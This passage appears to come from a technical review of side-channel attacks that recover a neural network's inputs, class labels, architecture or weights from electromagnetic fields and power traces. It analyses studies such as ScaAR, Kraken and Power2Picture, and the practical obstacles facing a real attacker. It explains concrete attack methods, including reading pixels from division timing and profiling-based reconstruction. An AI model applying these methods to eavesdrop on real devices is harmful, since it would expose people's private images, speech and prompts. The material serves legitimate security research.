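A real attacker would profile one device, then pack up the equipment and set it up again near another. Liu and colleagues tested only the effect of setting up again. In their CNN3 experiment, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 80.0% after the equipment was remounted. If each figure comes from about 1,000 test traces, the true drop could be from 1 to 8 percentage points. Remounting therefore probably makes the attack less accurate, but most of the accuracy remained.

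A second device is a harder test because the same calculation produces slightly different traces on it. Two chips of the same design differ slightly in their transistors, and the capacitors and soldering around them vary too. Liu and colleagues report no test of ScaAR on a second board. Alhalawani and colleagues split one collection of traces into training and test sets, so they tested neither a second device nor a separate session. They list variation between sessions as a difficulty for a real attacker and suggest profiling over several sessions to overcome it.

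The best evidence on whether an attack trained on one device works on another comes from attacks that recover secrets other than inputs. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recovered the architecture of networks running on Nvidia graphics cards. They put a $3 magnetic sensor beside the card's power cable and trained an attack model to identify which kind of step, such as convolution or pooling, the card was running at each moment. When they trained the model on one GTX 1080 and tested it on another in a different computer, it was right for 94.5% of the readings. When they trained and tested it on the same Titan V, it was right for about 97%.

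The method transferred less well between different types of graphics card. An attack model trained on newer cards did poorly on an old GTX 960, but one trained on one variant of the GTX 1080 worked on another. Maia and colleagues kept the software versions the same because an update might change the signal.

In slides for a Dutch engineering conference, Batina reports a similar test with phones. The attack, Screen Gleaning, reads a six-digit security code from the electromagnetic field of a phone's display. Its classifier was 61.5% accurate when the researchers trained it on one phone and tested it on another of the same model.

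| What changed between profiling and attack | Secret | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment remounted, same board (ScaAR) | Class of the picture | 84.4% fell to 80.0% |
| Different circuit, same model of board (Liu and colleagues, 2026) | Class of the picture | At most about 15% |
| Different card of the same model (Maia and colleagues) | Kind of step | 94.5% |
| Different phone of the same model (Batina) | Security code on the screen | 61.5% |

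None of these tests shows how well ScaAR would work on a second device with the same circuit. The graphics-card result is encouraging for an attacker, but the signals from a convolution and a pooling step differ so much that one can tell them apart by eye. The signals from processing an image of a dog and an image of a truck differ far less, and variation between two boards could hide that difference.

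### Finding the start and keeping time

The attacker must also find where in the recording the inference begins, without the output-pin signal that the researchers used on the Raspberry Pis.

To test how much a wrong starting point matters, Liu and colleagues shifted their test traces by random amounts and filled the gaps with zeros. At a shift ratio of 0.1, each trace could move by up to 10% of its length in either direction, or up to 0.4 milliseconds for a 4-millisecond trace of 10 million readings. The attack became noticeably less accurate but kept most of its effectiveness. An attacker who can find the start only roughly could therefore still learn something.

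Alhalawani and colleagues also used a signal from an output pin to cut their traces to length, including the test traces. They argue that an attacker could find the right part of a recording by comparing it with known patterns. This seems feasible because their plots show the model's 16 main layers one after another, but they did not test the attack that way.

A change in clock speed stretches or compresses a trace, so shifting the whole trace doesn't imitate that change. If the victim's processor ran 10% slower than the attacker's, the beginning of a trace of 10 million readings would still line up, but an event halfway through would arrive more than half a million readings late. Processors change speed often to save power or avoid overheating. In *Kraken*, the clock of an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card rose from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz when the researchers gave it more inputs to process at once.

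The researchers held the clock steady in the Raspberry Pi experiments, so the attack remains untested with a changing clock. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest using more specialised measuring equipment to address this. That could help an attacker record a faster chip, but it wouldn't undo the stretching of the signal. The attacker could instead profile the device at each of its usual speeds, then identify the victim device's speed from the recording and choose the matching attack model. A change of speed partway through an inference would be harder to handle.

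A fast clock may hinder the attack less than a changing one. Liu and colleagues ran the Raspberry Pi 3 at 600 MHz, half its normal speed, and slowed a Raspberry Pi 5 to 300 MHz, an eighth of its normal speed, for early tests of a language model. Alhalawani and colleagues later ran a Raspberry Pi 5 at 1,500 MHz and could still recognise words, although they took only one reading for every three clock cycles (about 11.25 million readings in 22.5 milliseconds). The useful part of the signal was below 150 MHz, a tenth of the clock frequency.

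An attacker may not need to capture every clock cycle, at least when the calculation is long. Alhalawani and colleagues got 22.5 milliseconds of signal per word from a single large multiplication. A small image classifier running at full speed may finish its most revealing layer much sooner.

### Other programs and a closed case

The Raspberry Pi traces included some interference from background programs, but Liu and colleagues ran only one inference at a time. They expect an attack on several simultaneous inferences to need much more effort.

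The formula for Δ, the distance between two classes relative to the noise, gives a rough estimate of how much a second program would reduce the attacker's accuracy. If Δ is 4, the attacker is right 98% of the time. If a second program then adds independent noise three times as strong as the existing noise, Δ falls to 4/√(1 + 3²) ≈ 1.3, and the attacker is right about 74% of the time. If the second program is running inference on another picture, the attacker also has to work out which part of the signal belongs to which picture.

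A case would weaken the signal by keeping the probe farther from the capacitors, which it could sit right next to on the bare boards. The magnetic field of a small loop of current falls with the cube of the distance, so moving the probe from 5 millimetres away to 5 centimetres would make the signal about a thousand times weaker. An amplifier can't make up for this, because it amplifies the noise too. In ScaAR's threat model, the attacker does not touch or open the victim's device, but neither ScaAR nor the language-model attack was tested on a device in a case.

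### What attackers have learned from farther away

All the attacks that recovered an input's attribute from an ordinary network's electromagnetic field used a probe close to the board or chip. Other attacks have worked from farther away, because the field doesn't fall with the cube of the distance forever. Far enough from the source, the remaining field is a radio wave, which weakens only in proportion to distance. *Kraken* estimates where this far field begins from the size of the source, D, and the wavelength, λ:

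boundary = 2D²/λ

The chip in the RTX 4090 is 2.5 centimetres across, and its clock signal has a wavelength of about 12 centimetres, which puts the near-field boundary about 1 centimetre away. The researchers caution that something other than the chip may be the source. For a source much smaller than the wavelength, λ/2π is a better estimate of the boundary. It gives about 2 centimetres for this clock but more than 30 centimetres for signals below 150 MHz, such as those that revealed the language model's words. A distant attacker would therefore do better to monitor changes in the clock signal's strength.

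*CLAIRVOYANCE*, by Liang, Zhan and colleagues, used the signal from a graphics card's memory clock to recover network architectures from several metres away, even through a wall. That signal is much stronger than the one from the processor's clock. But the *Kraken* researchers wanted to recover the weights, so they chose the processor's clock, expecting its signal to depend more closely on the numbers in the calculation.

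| Secret | Device | Antenna or probe | What the attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the picture (ScaAR) | FPGA board, Raspberry Pi 3 | Next to a capacitor | One trace per picture |
| Architecture (Maia and colleagues) | Nvidia graphics cards | Millimetres from the power cable | One run on a large batch of inputs |
| Architecture (Liang and colleagues) | Graphics cards | Several metres, through a wall | Emissions from the memory clock |
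| Weights (*Kraken*) | Jetson Orin Nano at 920 MHz | Over the bare chip | Typically 100,000 to 300,000 traces, with chosen inputs |
| Single weights (*Kraken*) | RTX 4090 | 100 centimetres, through glass | 2 million traces, with seven neighbouring weights known |

The near-field attack in *Kraken* recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network. The Jetson's silicon is exposed, so the researchers could photograph its internal structure in infrared light and put the probe over the right part.

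The far-field attack was much more limited. It targeted one weight from each of three matrices in the language model Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers assumed they already knew the seven weights before each target, which left 5,106 possible values. They fed in 4,000 different inputs 500 times each and averaged the repeats. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. At 25 centimetres without the glass, half as many traces gave better results. The researchers say that exploiting the far-field leak is not yet practical.

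Averaging like this works for weights, which are the same in every run, but an eavesdropper who wants to learn a picture's class may get only one trace of that picture. Averaging 500 traces cuts the noise by a factor of √500 ≈ 22. If two classes had a Δ of 4 after averaging, Δ for a single trace would be about 0.18, and the attacker's success rate would fall from 98% to about 54%.

*Kraken* did find evidence that the far-field signal depends on the input. It compared traces of one fixed input with traces of random inputs, using 50,000 traces, and the leakage test showed large peaks. But with that many traces, the test can detect differences far too small to identify an input from a single trace. The card was also processing 32 copies of each input at once, which should produce a stronger signal than a single user's request. And the random inputs could differ from the fixed one in every respect,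 whereas two pictures from different classes may have a lot in common.

An attacker can also recover a network's architecture from a signal that contains no usable information about the input's values. Maia and colleagues found that the magnetic signal from the power cable depended on the input's size but not on its values. Their sensor took only 47,000 readings per second, each covering thousands of clock cycles, so it could have missed smaller effects. Still, recovering an architecture from across a room is poor evidence that an attacker could identify an input picture from there.

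The covert channel of Gu and colleagues comes closest to an attack on a network's output from a distance. It worked at 25 centimetres, but it required a network designed to leak.

### When the attribute is rare

An attacker who got past all these obstacles would still face the problem in the earlier hospital example, where two thirds of the people the attack model flagged were healthy. The problem is worse with a less accurate attack model. Suppose that 1% of inputs have the attribute, and that the attack model raises an alarm for 90% of those and for 5% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input has the attribute after an alarm is

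(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

Out of 10,000 inputs, 90 of the alarms would be right and 495 would be wrong.

A second, independent alarm about the same person would help a lot:

(0.01 × 0.90²) / (0.01 × 0.90² + 0.99 × 0.05²) ≈ 77%

A third alarm would raise the figure to 98%, but only if the alarms are independent, and alarms from traces of the same picture usually aren't. If something in the picture misled the attack model the first time, it will probably do so again. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of being repeated, instead of 5%, two alarms leave the attacker only about 25% certain. Traces of different pictures of the same thing would be better evidence than repeated traces of one picture.

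These numbers are made up, but ScaAR's results allow a rough comparison. The attack on ResNet18 classified 89.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it would wrongly label about 1.2% of other pictures "dog". In a collection where 1% of the pictures showed dogs, 43% of the pictures it labelled "dog" would actually show one. For the attack on the MLP, which was 54.7% accurate, the figure would be only 10%.

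The attacker can also act only on the most confident predictions. If a stricter threshold detected half of the true cases and raised false alarms for 0.5% of the rest, about half of its alarms would be correct. The attacker would miss half of the true cases, but that may not matter to someone looking for any victim rather than a particular one.

### Pictures the attacker didn't prepare for

ScaAR's attack model can output only the ten classes it was trained on, so it will label a picture of a giraffe as a dog, a truck or another of those classes. Liu and colleagues tested only pictures from those classes. If a tenth of a victim's photographs belonged to them, an attack that was 90% accurate on that tenth would label only 9% of the whole collection correctly.

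To deal with pictures outside the ten classes, the attacker could ignore low-probability predictions, but an attack model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer, as Alhalawani and colleagues found with words they had not profiled. The attacker could instead add an eleventh class, "something else", and train the model on traces of many other kinds of pictures. This would take longer, and the traces couldn't cover everything a victim might photograph.

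### The locked phone

Liu and colleagues describe a scenario in which an antenna is hidden beside a locked phone that is labelling its owner's photographs. This combines nearly all of these difficulties. The attack model would have to work on a second device in a closed case. The phone's clock speed would change, other programs might be running, and the attacker would have no signal marking the start of each inference. Many phones also run neural networks on a dedicated part of the chip, which none of these experiments examined.

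Some parts of the scenario are realistic. *Capacitive Touchscreens at Risk* (2025) describes an attack that recovers handwriting from the field of a phone's touchscreen while the phone lies on a table in a library or meeting room. It assumes that the attacker can identify the model of phone from its network traffic or Bluetooth signals, and the same method would tell a ScaAR attacker which phone to buy for profiling. The attacker could also hide the antenna. According to Batina, Screen Gleaning was still 65.8% accurate on a Huawei phone through 200 pages of a magazine. But a display redraws the same code many times a second, which gives the attacker many copies of the signal, whereas the phone may label each photograph only once.

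A phone that labels a large collection in one go would give the attacker many traces. The attacker could use them to learn what the owner photographs often, but would have trouble finding a single compromising picture. With 1,000 photographs and the same attack model as before (90% detection and 5% false alarms), the attacker should expect about 50 alarms, give or take 7, if none of the photographs has the attribute. If ten have it, the expected number is about 58, which is hard to tell from chance. If 100 have it, the expected number is about 135, and the attacker could be sure that some of the photographs have the attribute.

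A more promising target would be a mass-produced device that runs one network all day at a constant speed, such as a simple camera or sensor with a thin plastic case. The attacker could buy and profile an identical device, then hide a probe against the victim's device. But nobody has published a test of ScaAR through a case or on a unit other than the one profiled.

None of the studies described here reports that anyone has used such an attack on a real victim. That is only weak evidence that nobody has, because passive listening leaves no record on the device.

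## Is naming the class easier than rebuilding the whole input?

ScaAR recovers one fact about an input. Most earlier attacks on inputs were designed to reconstruct the input itself, such as the pixels of a picture. An attacker who reconstructs a picture can look at it and learn its class, along with everything else it shows.

Some of these attacks measure the electromagnetic field with a probe. Others measure power, either on the chip's supply line or with sensors built into the chip. Both signals come from the same switching currents, but an attack that works with one may not work with the other.

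Researchers often judge rebuilt pictures by recognition accuracy, the share that an ordinary classifier labels correctly. On datasets with ten classes, these accuracies are roughly comparable with ScaAR's.

### Silhouettes from a threshold

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *I Know What You See*, measured the power an FPGA used while it classified MNIST digits. The network's first layer used a line buffer, a circuit that takes in one pixel per clock cycle and calculates the convolution for one small window of the picture. If all the pixels in the window are the same, little changes in the circuit between cycles, so it uses little power.

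The attacker counts how many cycles used each level of power. Background cycles cluster at low power, so the attacker sets a threshold where the count drops most steeply. The attacker then labels cycles below the threshold as background and the rest as foreground, which produces a silhouette. This requires knowing the picture's size and the first layer's layout, but not the weights.

With a 3×3 window, the attack labelled 86.2% of pixels correctly, but calling every pixel background would score about 81%, because about four fifths of the pixels in MNIST are black. The recognition accuracy of 81.6% is better evidence that the digits remained recognizable. It fell to 64.6% with a 5×5 window. A cycle is quiet only if the whole window is uniform, so a larger window makes the strokes thicker, and a thickened 1 can be mistaken for an 8.

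Wei and colleagues also considered an attacker who can run their own pictures through the device beforehand. In each cycle, the power depends on 12 pixels, which have 256¹² ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ possible combinations, far too many to try. But the layer processes the same pixels with many blocks of weights, and the power readings for nine of these blocks serve as a fingerprint of the 12 pixels. The attacker stores the fingerprints from 300 known pictures, then looks up the closest matches for each cycle of the victim's trace.

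The attacker is typically left with more than a thousand candidates per cycle. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the attacker picks the candidates that agree on the pixels they share. Digits rebuilt this way had a recognition accuracy of 89.8%. Averaging the candidates instead lowered this to 15%, although the average error per pixel rose only from 1.65 to 2.98 on a scale of 0 to 255. A picture can be close to the original pixel by pixel and still be unrecognisable, because a few wrong pixels at the edge of a stroke can change the digit.

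Wei and colleagues also tried both methods on one mammogram. The silhouette preserved the breast's outline, and the fingerprints, which still came from handwritten digits, added some shading. An eavesdropper could tell which organ the scan showed. The researchers acknowledge that the silhouette attack needs a large, plain background and that both attacks need a line buffer.

### Working backwards from known weights

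Correlation analysis can recover a network's weights from known inputs. In *CSI Neural Network*, an early version of their work on copying networks, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) reversed the method, using the electromagnetic field of a small microcontroller to recover an unknown input from known weights.

The attacker normally compares many traces in which the secret stays the same. When the network processes an input only once, the attacker has just one trace, but it contains many calculations with the same secret because the first layer multiplies each input value by many weights, one after another. The attacker cuts the trace into pieces, one per multiplication, and treats them as separate measurements.

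Suppose the first four weights are 3, 5, 6 and 7. If the input is 3, the products in binary contain 2, 4, 2 and 3 ones. If the input is 5, they contain 4, 3, 4 and 3. Under the Hamming-weight model, a trace whose four pieces are weak, strong, weak and medium fits an input of 3.

Real measurements are noisy, so Batina and colleagues needed at least 20 multiplications to recover a value reliably. This is a modest requirement, since they consider 40 first-layer neurons enough for the attack to work very well. They presented the result again in *Poster: Recovering the input of neural networks via single shot side-channel attacks* (2019).

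Having to know the weights is a bigger obstacle. The attacker must also repeat the analysis for every pixel and know exactly when each multiplication happens.

### Arithmetic that takes longer for some pixels

In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) recovered input images exactly, including photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured the power consumption of an ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller, mainly to see how long each operation took and which steps it contained.

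One of their attacks exploits a common preparatory step, dividing each pixel by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. A pixel of 204 becomes 0.8, or 0.11001100… in binary. The first eight binary places are the number 204 itself, and the same is true of every pixel value below 255. The chip has no hardware for division, so the program works out the places one at a time, as in long division, and subtracts only if the next place is a 1. Each subtraction adds a second peak to the power trace, so the attacker can read the pixel bit by bit without needing any of the network's weights, much as an eavesdropper reads an RSA key from squarings and multiplications.

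Another attack uses the timing of floating-point multiplication, which this chip also does in software. A floating-point number has a mantissa and an exponent. For 200, which is 1.5625 × 2⁷, these are 1.5625 and 7. How long a multiplication takes depends on both numbers' mantissas, so the times for multiplying one pixel by all the different weights in the first layer form a fingerprint of the pixel's mantissa. The attack recovers the exponent from an earlier step, the pixel's conversion from an integer to a floating-point number, which also takes longer for some values than for others.

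A third method targets networks that skip multiplications by zero. Black pixels have a value of zero, so the time saved distinguishes them from the rest. This gives reasonable outlines of MNIST digits but is no use for ordinary photographs, which have few pixels that are exactly zero.

The exact results depend heavily on the chip. On an ARM Cortex-M0+, a more modern microcontroller, the conversion step revealed almost nothing, although software division still leaked. On a RISC-V chip with a hardware divider, division always took 32 cycles, so the first attack failed. Maji and colleagues judged that the floating-point attack would be difficult there too. They also switched off the chip's other functions and used trigger signals to find the start and end of the calculation.

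### Listening to the bus

Instead of the calculation, an attacker can target the bus, the set of parallel wires that carries a picture to the accelerator. Thu, Méndez Real and colleagues measured the electromagnetic field of the AXI bus inside a chip that combines a processor with an FPGA. In *Bus Electrocardiogram* (2023), they used MNIST digits to show that the pulses in the field follow the data.

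Méndez Real (2025), in *Security of Embedded AI*, describes how a companion study turned this into an attack. A 32-bit bus can carry four 8-bit pixels at a time. When the picture changes from black to white, many wires go from 0 to 1 together, and when it changes back, they go from 1 to 0. These changes produce pulses of opposite sign, which show the attacker where the digit begins and ends on each row. The attacker can then separate the digit from the background with a threshold, using only one trace and no weights or training.

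Recognition accuracy was 83.7% for the rebuilt digits and 89% for the originals. With templates from a similar device, the researchers could also estimate how many wires had changed. These estimates made little difference for digits but raised accuracy on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, from 60% to 73%. The researchers held the probe only a tenth of a millimetre away when they first mapped the field.

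Méndez Real compares the bus attack with ScaAR's result for LeNet5 on MNIST. The bus attack's accuracy was about 6% lower than the victim network's, while ScaAR's was 13.8% lower (74.5% against 86.4%). This comparison favours reconstruction, but the two gaps measure different things. The bus attack's accuracy depends on the classifier applied to the rebuilt picture, and a better classifier might have recognised more of the digits. ScaAR's attack model predicts the true class directly and can even be more accurate than the victim network. It is fairer to compare the attacks' own accuracies, which still favour the bus attack, at 83.7% against ScaAR's 74.5%.

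### Networks that turn a trace into a picture

All the attacks above exploit something specific about the chip or its software. *Power2Picture* (Huegle, Gotthard and colleagues, 2023; reprinted in Meyers's thesis) instead trains a neural network to produce the input picture from the trace. Like ScaAR, it starts with a profiling phase, but it pairs each trace with the picture rather than a class label.

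The researchers monitored power use through sensors on the FPGA that detect small changes in its supply voltage. They considered a cloud service in which several customers share one FPGA, so one customer could place sensors next to another's network.

The network that rebuilds the picture, called the generator, learns to minimise the difference between its output g and the original o:

loss = MSE(g, o) + MSE(∂g/∂x, ∂o/∂x) + MSE(∂g/∂y, ∂o/∂y)

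MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels. The second and third terms compare how quickly brightness changes from left to right and from top to bottom, so misplaced or blurred edges increase the generator's loss further. The researchers found that these terms improved the pictures considerably.

| Board | Pictures | Recognition accuracy | Accuracy on the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second PYNQ-Z1, 25 °C | Digits | 96.4% | 98.7% |
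| Second PYNQ-Z1, 70 °C | Digits | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| PYNQ-Z1, victim retrained | Digits | 92.9% | 98.9% |
| Second PYNQ-Z1, 25 °C | Clothing | 65.0% | 88.0% |
| ZCU104, same board | Digits | 73.0% | 98.9% |
| ZCU104, second board | Digits | 55.1% | 98.9% |

(Each row gives the better of two versions of the attack, which differ in whether the training pictures had been rounded as they are on the FPGA.)

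These results help show whether an attack on inputs works on a second device, which the ScaAR experiments left open. On the small PYNQ-Z1 board, the attack worked very well on a second unit, even with a recompiled circuit and at a different temperature. On the ZCU104, the board model that ScaAR used, the attack did 18 percentage points worse on another unit. Both results come from sensors inside the chip. An electromagnetic attack could lose more between units, because its probe also has to be put back in exactly the same place.

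The generator still produced recognisable digits for the retrained victim, which had the same architecture as the network in the profiling phase but different weights. An attacker who knows which public architecture a device uses may therefore not need the exact weights, at least for digits.

### An electromagnetic attack on Google's Edge TPU

*Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Power2Picture, extends the approach to a commercial chip and an external probe. The target was the Google Coral Edge TPU, a low-power chip for running neural networks in small devices. The team built a dedicated setup to record the chip's electromagnetic field in high resolution during inference. They then combined profiling with a generative network and a task-specific loss function to reconstruct images that the chip had processed with different network architectures.

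This result is relevant to the comparison with ScaAR because it combines an electromagnetic probe, a commercial accelerator and input reconstruction. The FPGA attacks may not work on ordinary products, since researchers can often inspect or modify an FPGA's circuits. The Edge TPU is closer to the dedicated accelerators in phones in that it is a finished chip, but the result doesn't show that the attack would work from outside a phone.

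### Rebuilding speech

Reibold, Meyers and Tahoori (2026), in *Talking Traces*, applied the method to sound, again with voltage sensors on an FPGA. The victim network recognised spoken words from the Google Speech Commands dataset, which has 105,829 one-second recordings of 35 words by 2,618 speakers. Random guessing would be right 2.9% of the time.

The network received each recording as a spectrogram of 80×81 values, about eight times as many as an MNIST picture has pixels. The attack has three stages:

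1. An encoder compresses the trace into 256 numbers.
2. A decoder expands these numbers into a rough spectrogram.
3. A diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise from spectrograms, refines the result step by step.

Training uses a perceptual loss as well as the squared error. The researchers give the original and rebuilt spectrograms to a separate speech classifier and compare the outputs of one of its middle layers. This encourages the attack to reproduce the features that matter for recognising a word, as well as the spectrogram's average brightness.

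The researchers captured ten traces for each recording, so they could compare an attacker who can average repeated runs with one who has a single trace.

| Board | Traces | Without diffusion | With diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYNQ-Z2 | Average of ten | 78.5% | 81.5% |
| PYNQ-Z2 | Single | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| ZCU104 | Average of ten | 68.9% | 73.8% |
| ZCU104 | Single | 55.9% | 62.7% |

The victim network recognised 92.2% of the original spectrograms. When the rebuilt spectrograms were converted back to sound, people could understand the words. The attack did much worse on a second victim network that took the raw sound wave as input. Recognition accuracy there was at most 35.8%, and the attack recovered the recording's loudness at each moment but not its frequencies.

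A diffusion model can produce a clean spectrogram of the wrong word, because it has learned what speech generally looks like. The gains in the table are still real, since recognition accuracy counts only correct words. But a listener who hears a clear word cannot tell whether it came from the trace or from the model's training on other recordings.

Reibold and colleagues also tested their attack on words it had not trained on. In each of seven experiments, they left five of the 35 words out of the training data and then tested on all 35. The average accuracy was 74.4%. If each word was left out once and the attack was still 81% accurate on the words it had trained on, it must have been right about 35% of the time on the new ones. That is much lower, but still about twelve times better than guessing. ScaAR's attack model, by contrast, would always be wrong about a class it had not trained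 on.

The researchers assumed the attacker knows the victim's network, including its weights, as with a public model. They synchronised the traces with a signal from the accelerator. They list differences between the attacker's and the victim's devices as a remaining difficulty.

### An MRI scan from an analog chip

The attack in *Late Breaking Results* (Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues, 2026) needed no training. It used real power measurements from an experimental chip that avoids moving data back and forth by multiplying inside its memory with analog voltages. Earlier studies of such chips used simulated power traces.

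The chip processes each 8-bit pixel one bit at a time, from the least significant bit to the most significant. In each step, its current depends on how many of the input bits are 1. The attacker measures the highest current in each step and rescales it to a number between 0 and 1, ã₀ for the least significant bit up to ã₇ for the most significant. The brightness of the pixel is then roughly

b = ã₀ + 2ã₁ + 4ã₂ + … + 128ã₇

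Suppose every pixel in a small region has the value 200, which is 11001000 in binary. The current is high in the steps for 8, 64 and 128 and low in the others, so the sum is 8 + 64 + 128 = 200. If the pixels differ, the sum is roughly their average. The first layer processes windows of 3×3 pixels, so the rebuilt picture would be slightly blurred even with perfect measurements.

The researchers tried this on a brain scan and scored the result with the mean structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures. The score was 0.68 for one of the chip's two power supplies and 0.71 for the other. With the true input bits instead of measurements, the same method scored 0.92, so most of the loss came from the measurements.

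A score of 0.71 is hard to interpret by itself. In Power2Picture, one set of digits scored 0.60 and was recognized with 67% accuracy, while another scored only 0.57 but was recognized with 94% accuracy. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues published the result for one scan. The rebuilt image clearly shows the main structures of the brain, but they did not test whether a doctor or a classifier could still find a disease in it. The attacker must know how the chip divides up its work and have access to its supply pins, but does not need to know the weights.

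### Do the objections to reconstruction hold up?

Liu and colleagues presented ScaAR partly as an answer to the weaknesses of reconstruction attacks. They argued that these attacks need the victim model's weights or details of its design, work only on simple images, rely on averaging repeated runs, and suffer from mode collapse when they use generative networks. The later work weakens most of these objections, some more than others.

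| Attack | Signal | What it depends on | Most varied input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Power | A line buffer | Digits, one mammogram |
| Batina and colleagues | Electromagnetic | Known weights | Single input values |
| Maji and colleagues | Power and timing | Software arithmetic that varies in time | Photographs |
| Thu and colleagues | Electromagnetic | Access to the field of the bus | Clothing |
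| Power2Picture | Power (on-chip) | Profiling | Clothing |
| Pankner and colleagues | Electromagnetic | Profiling | Images on an Edge TPU |
| Reibold and colleagues | Power (on-chip) | Profiling the same network | 35 spoken words |
| Wilhelmstätter and colleagues | Power | Bit-by-bit processing | One brain scan |

The objection about weights applies fully only to correlation analysis. The silhouette, bus and in-memory attacks don't use them. Reibold and colleagues assume the attacker knows them, but mainly so that the attacker can profile the same network. ScaAR also profiled the network it attacked. Needing details of the design is a more lasting problem. The attacks in the table that have no training phase all exploit a particular feature of the hardware or software. Maji and colleagues' results show that such a feature can easily disappear on the next chip.

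The FPGA attacks of the time were fairly criticised for rebuilding only simple pictures. Maji and colleagues had already recovered photographs exactly, but from a slow 8-bit chip. The 2026 work extends reconstruction to speech and a medical scan, but none of the FPGA attacks in the table has rebuilt colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10, for which ScaAR named the right class 89.4% of the time.

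The need to average repeated runs seriously limited some attacks. Méndez Real describes one with on-chip sensors that needed 3,000 runs of the same picture and reached 65% recognition accuracy. But the attacks by Batina and colleagues and by Thu and colleagues each used a single trace, and Reibold and colleagues measured how much results worsened without averaging. The drop was only half a percentage point on the PYNQ-Z2 with the diffusion model but 11 points on the ZCU104, so repeated runs still help when the signal is weak.

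The objection about mode collapse is the least convincing, because Power2Picture was not trained as a generative adversarial network, the kind of model in which mode collapse occurs. In such a network, a generator is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. The generator may end up producing the same few convincing pictures whatever the input. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason they found Power2Picture hard to reproduce on pictures more complicated than MNIST. Power2Picture has the layout of such a generator, but it was trained to match the original pictures directly, without a second network.

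It has a different weakness, which could look similar. The output that minimises the expected squared error is the average of all the pictures that could have produced the trace, weighted by probability. This remains true with the two edge terms, which are also squared errors. If a trace could equally well come from a black dog or a white dog, the best output is a grey dog. When the trace contains little information, the outputs move towards the same blurred average. The fall from 96.4% on digits to 65.0% on clothing suggests that Liu and colleagues were right about the difficulty, even if they misnamed it.

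### A class without a picture

The same reasoning explains how a trace can reveal the class but not the pixels. If a trace shows only that the picture is of a dog, a classifier trained on such traces can still label it correctly every time, but the best reconstruction by squared error is the average of all dog pictures, an unrecognisable brownish blur. With digits, the average of all the 3s still looks like a 3, so knowing the class is enough to produce a recognisable image.

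In principle, naming the class can never be harder than rebuilding the picture and then recognising it. The rebuilt picture comes entirely from the trace, so any guess based on the picture is also a guess based on the trace, and the best possible guess from the trace must be at least as good. It also takes far less information. Picking one of ten equally likely classes takes 3.32 bits, while an uncompressed CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 × 8 = 24,576 bits. (The real gap is smaller, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike.)

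But real attack models fall short of the best possible guess, and experiments on digits show no advantage for naming the class. ScaAR was 74.5% accurate for LeNet5 on the ZCU104. Power2Picture attacked another version of LeNet on the same model of board, and its rebuilt digits had a recognition accuracy of 73.0%. The two attacks used different sensors and different tools to build the circuits, so the similar results could be a coincidence.

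Each training example may also provide more information for a reconstruction attack than for a classification attack. A class label provides one value per trace, while an MNIST image provides 784 pixel values. This could make up for some of the extra difficulty of reconstruction, especially if the attacker has few traces.

Meyers argues that a network's output is harder to extract than its input, because power usually correlates only weakly with the final prediction. But Liu and colleagues suggested that their traces leaked more about the output than the input. The two claims are easier to reconcile if an attack model can infer the class from how the network processes the picture, without needing a strong signal from the last layer, which produces the prediction.

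For photographs, there is stronger evidence that naming the class is easier than rebuilding the input, because ScaAR has results on colour pictures and the FPGA reconstructions do not. But nobody has yet trained both kinds of attack on the same traces, recorded while a network processes photographs, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

The better aim also depends on what the attacker wants to know. A reconstruction lets them decide afterwards what to look for, and it can reveal something they had not prepared for, as with the new words in the speech experiment. But a reconstruction that shows a brain clearly may still blur out a small tumour. An attacker who cares only about the tumour might do better with labelled traces of scans with and without one, if such a small difference in the image changes the trace enough to detect.

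## What does a language model's field reveal?

A language model runs again for almost every word it writes, whereas an image classifier runs once per picture and produces one label. An eavesdropper can therefore record many separate calculations during a single reply, each of which depends on the text so far, including the user's prompt.

### How a model chooses the next word

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the model's work into two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt together and produces the first token of the reply. In the decode phase, it produces the rest of the reply one token at a time.

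At each step, the model condenses the text so far into a hidden state h, the list of numbers from which it calculates the next token. It multiplies h by a large table of weights W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

Each number in z is one token's score. Suppose h is (2, −1) and the rows for "hospital", "doctor" and "banana" are (2, −2), (3, 1) and (−1, 2). The score for "hospital" is 2 × 2 + (−2) × (−1) = 6, and the other two tokens score 5 and −4. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 73%, 27% and nearly zero, which the program uses to pick a token.

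The program then adds the chosen token to the text and feeds it back into the model, because the next choice depends on it. A reply that begins with "blood" may continue with "pressure" or "test", but one that begins with "lung" probably won't. Each token can therefore affect the trace twice, first through h in the step that produces it and then as an input to the next step.

### A pilot study with Qwen2

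The ScaAR study ended with a short experiment on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that Liu and colleagues ran on a slowed-down Raspberry Pi 5. They first compared two traces by eye. The longer reply had the longer trace because each extra token needs another decode step. An eavesdropper can therefore estimate the number of tokens in a reply without training an attack model.

The length of a reply can reveal sensitive information. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier research in which the number of output tokens depended on the language a model was translating into, or on the class it had assigned to a text. Anyone who could time the whole reply could guess at either.

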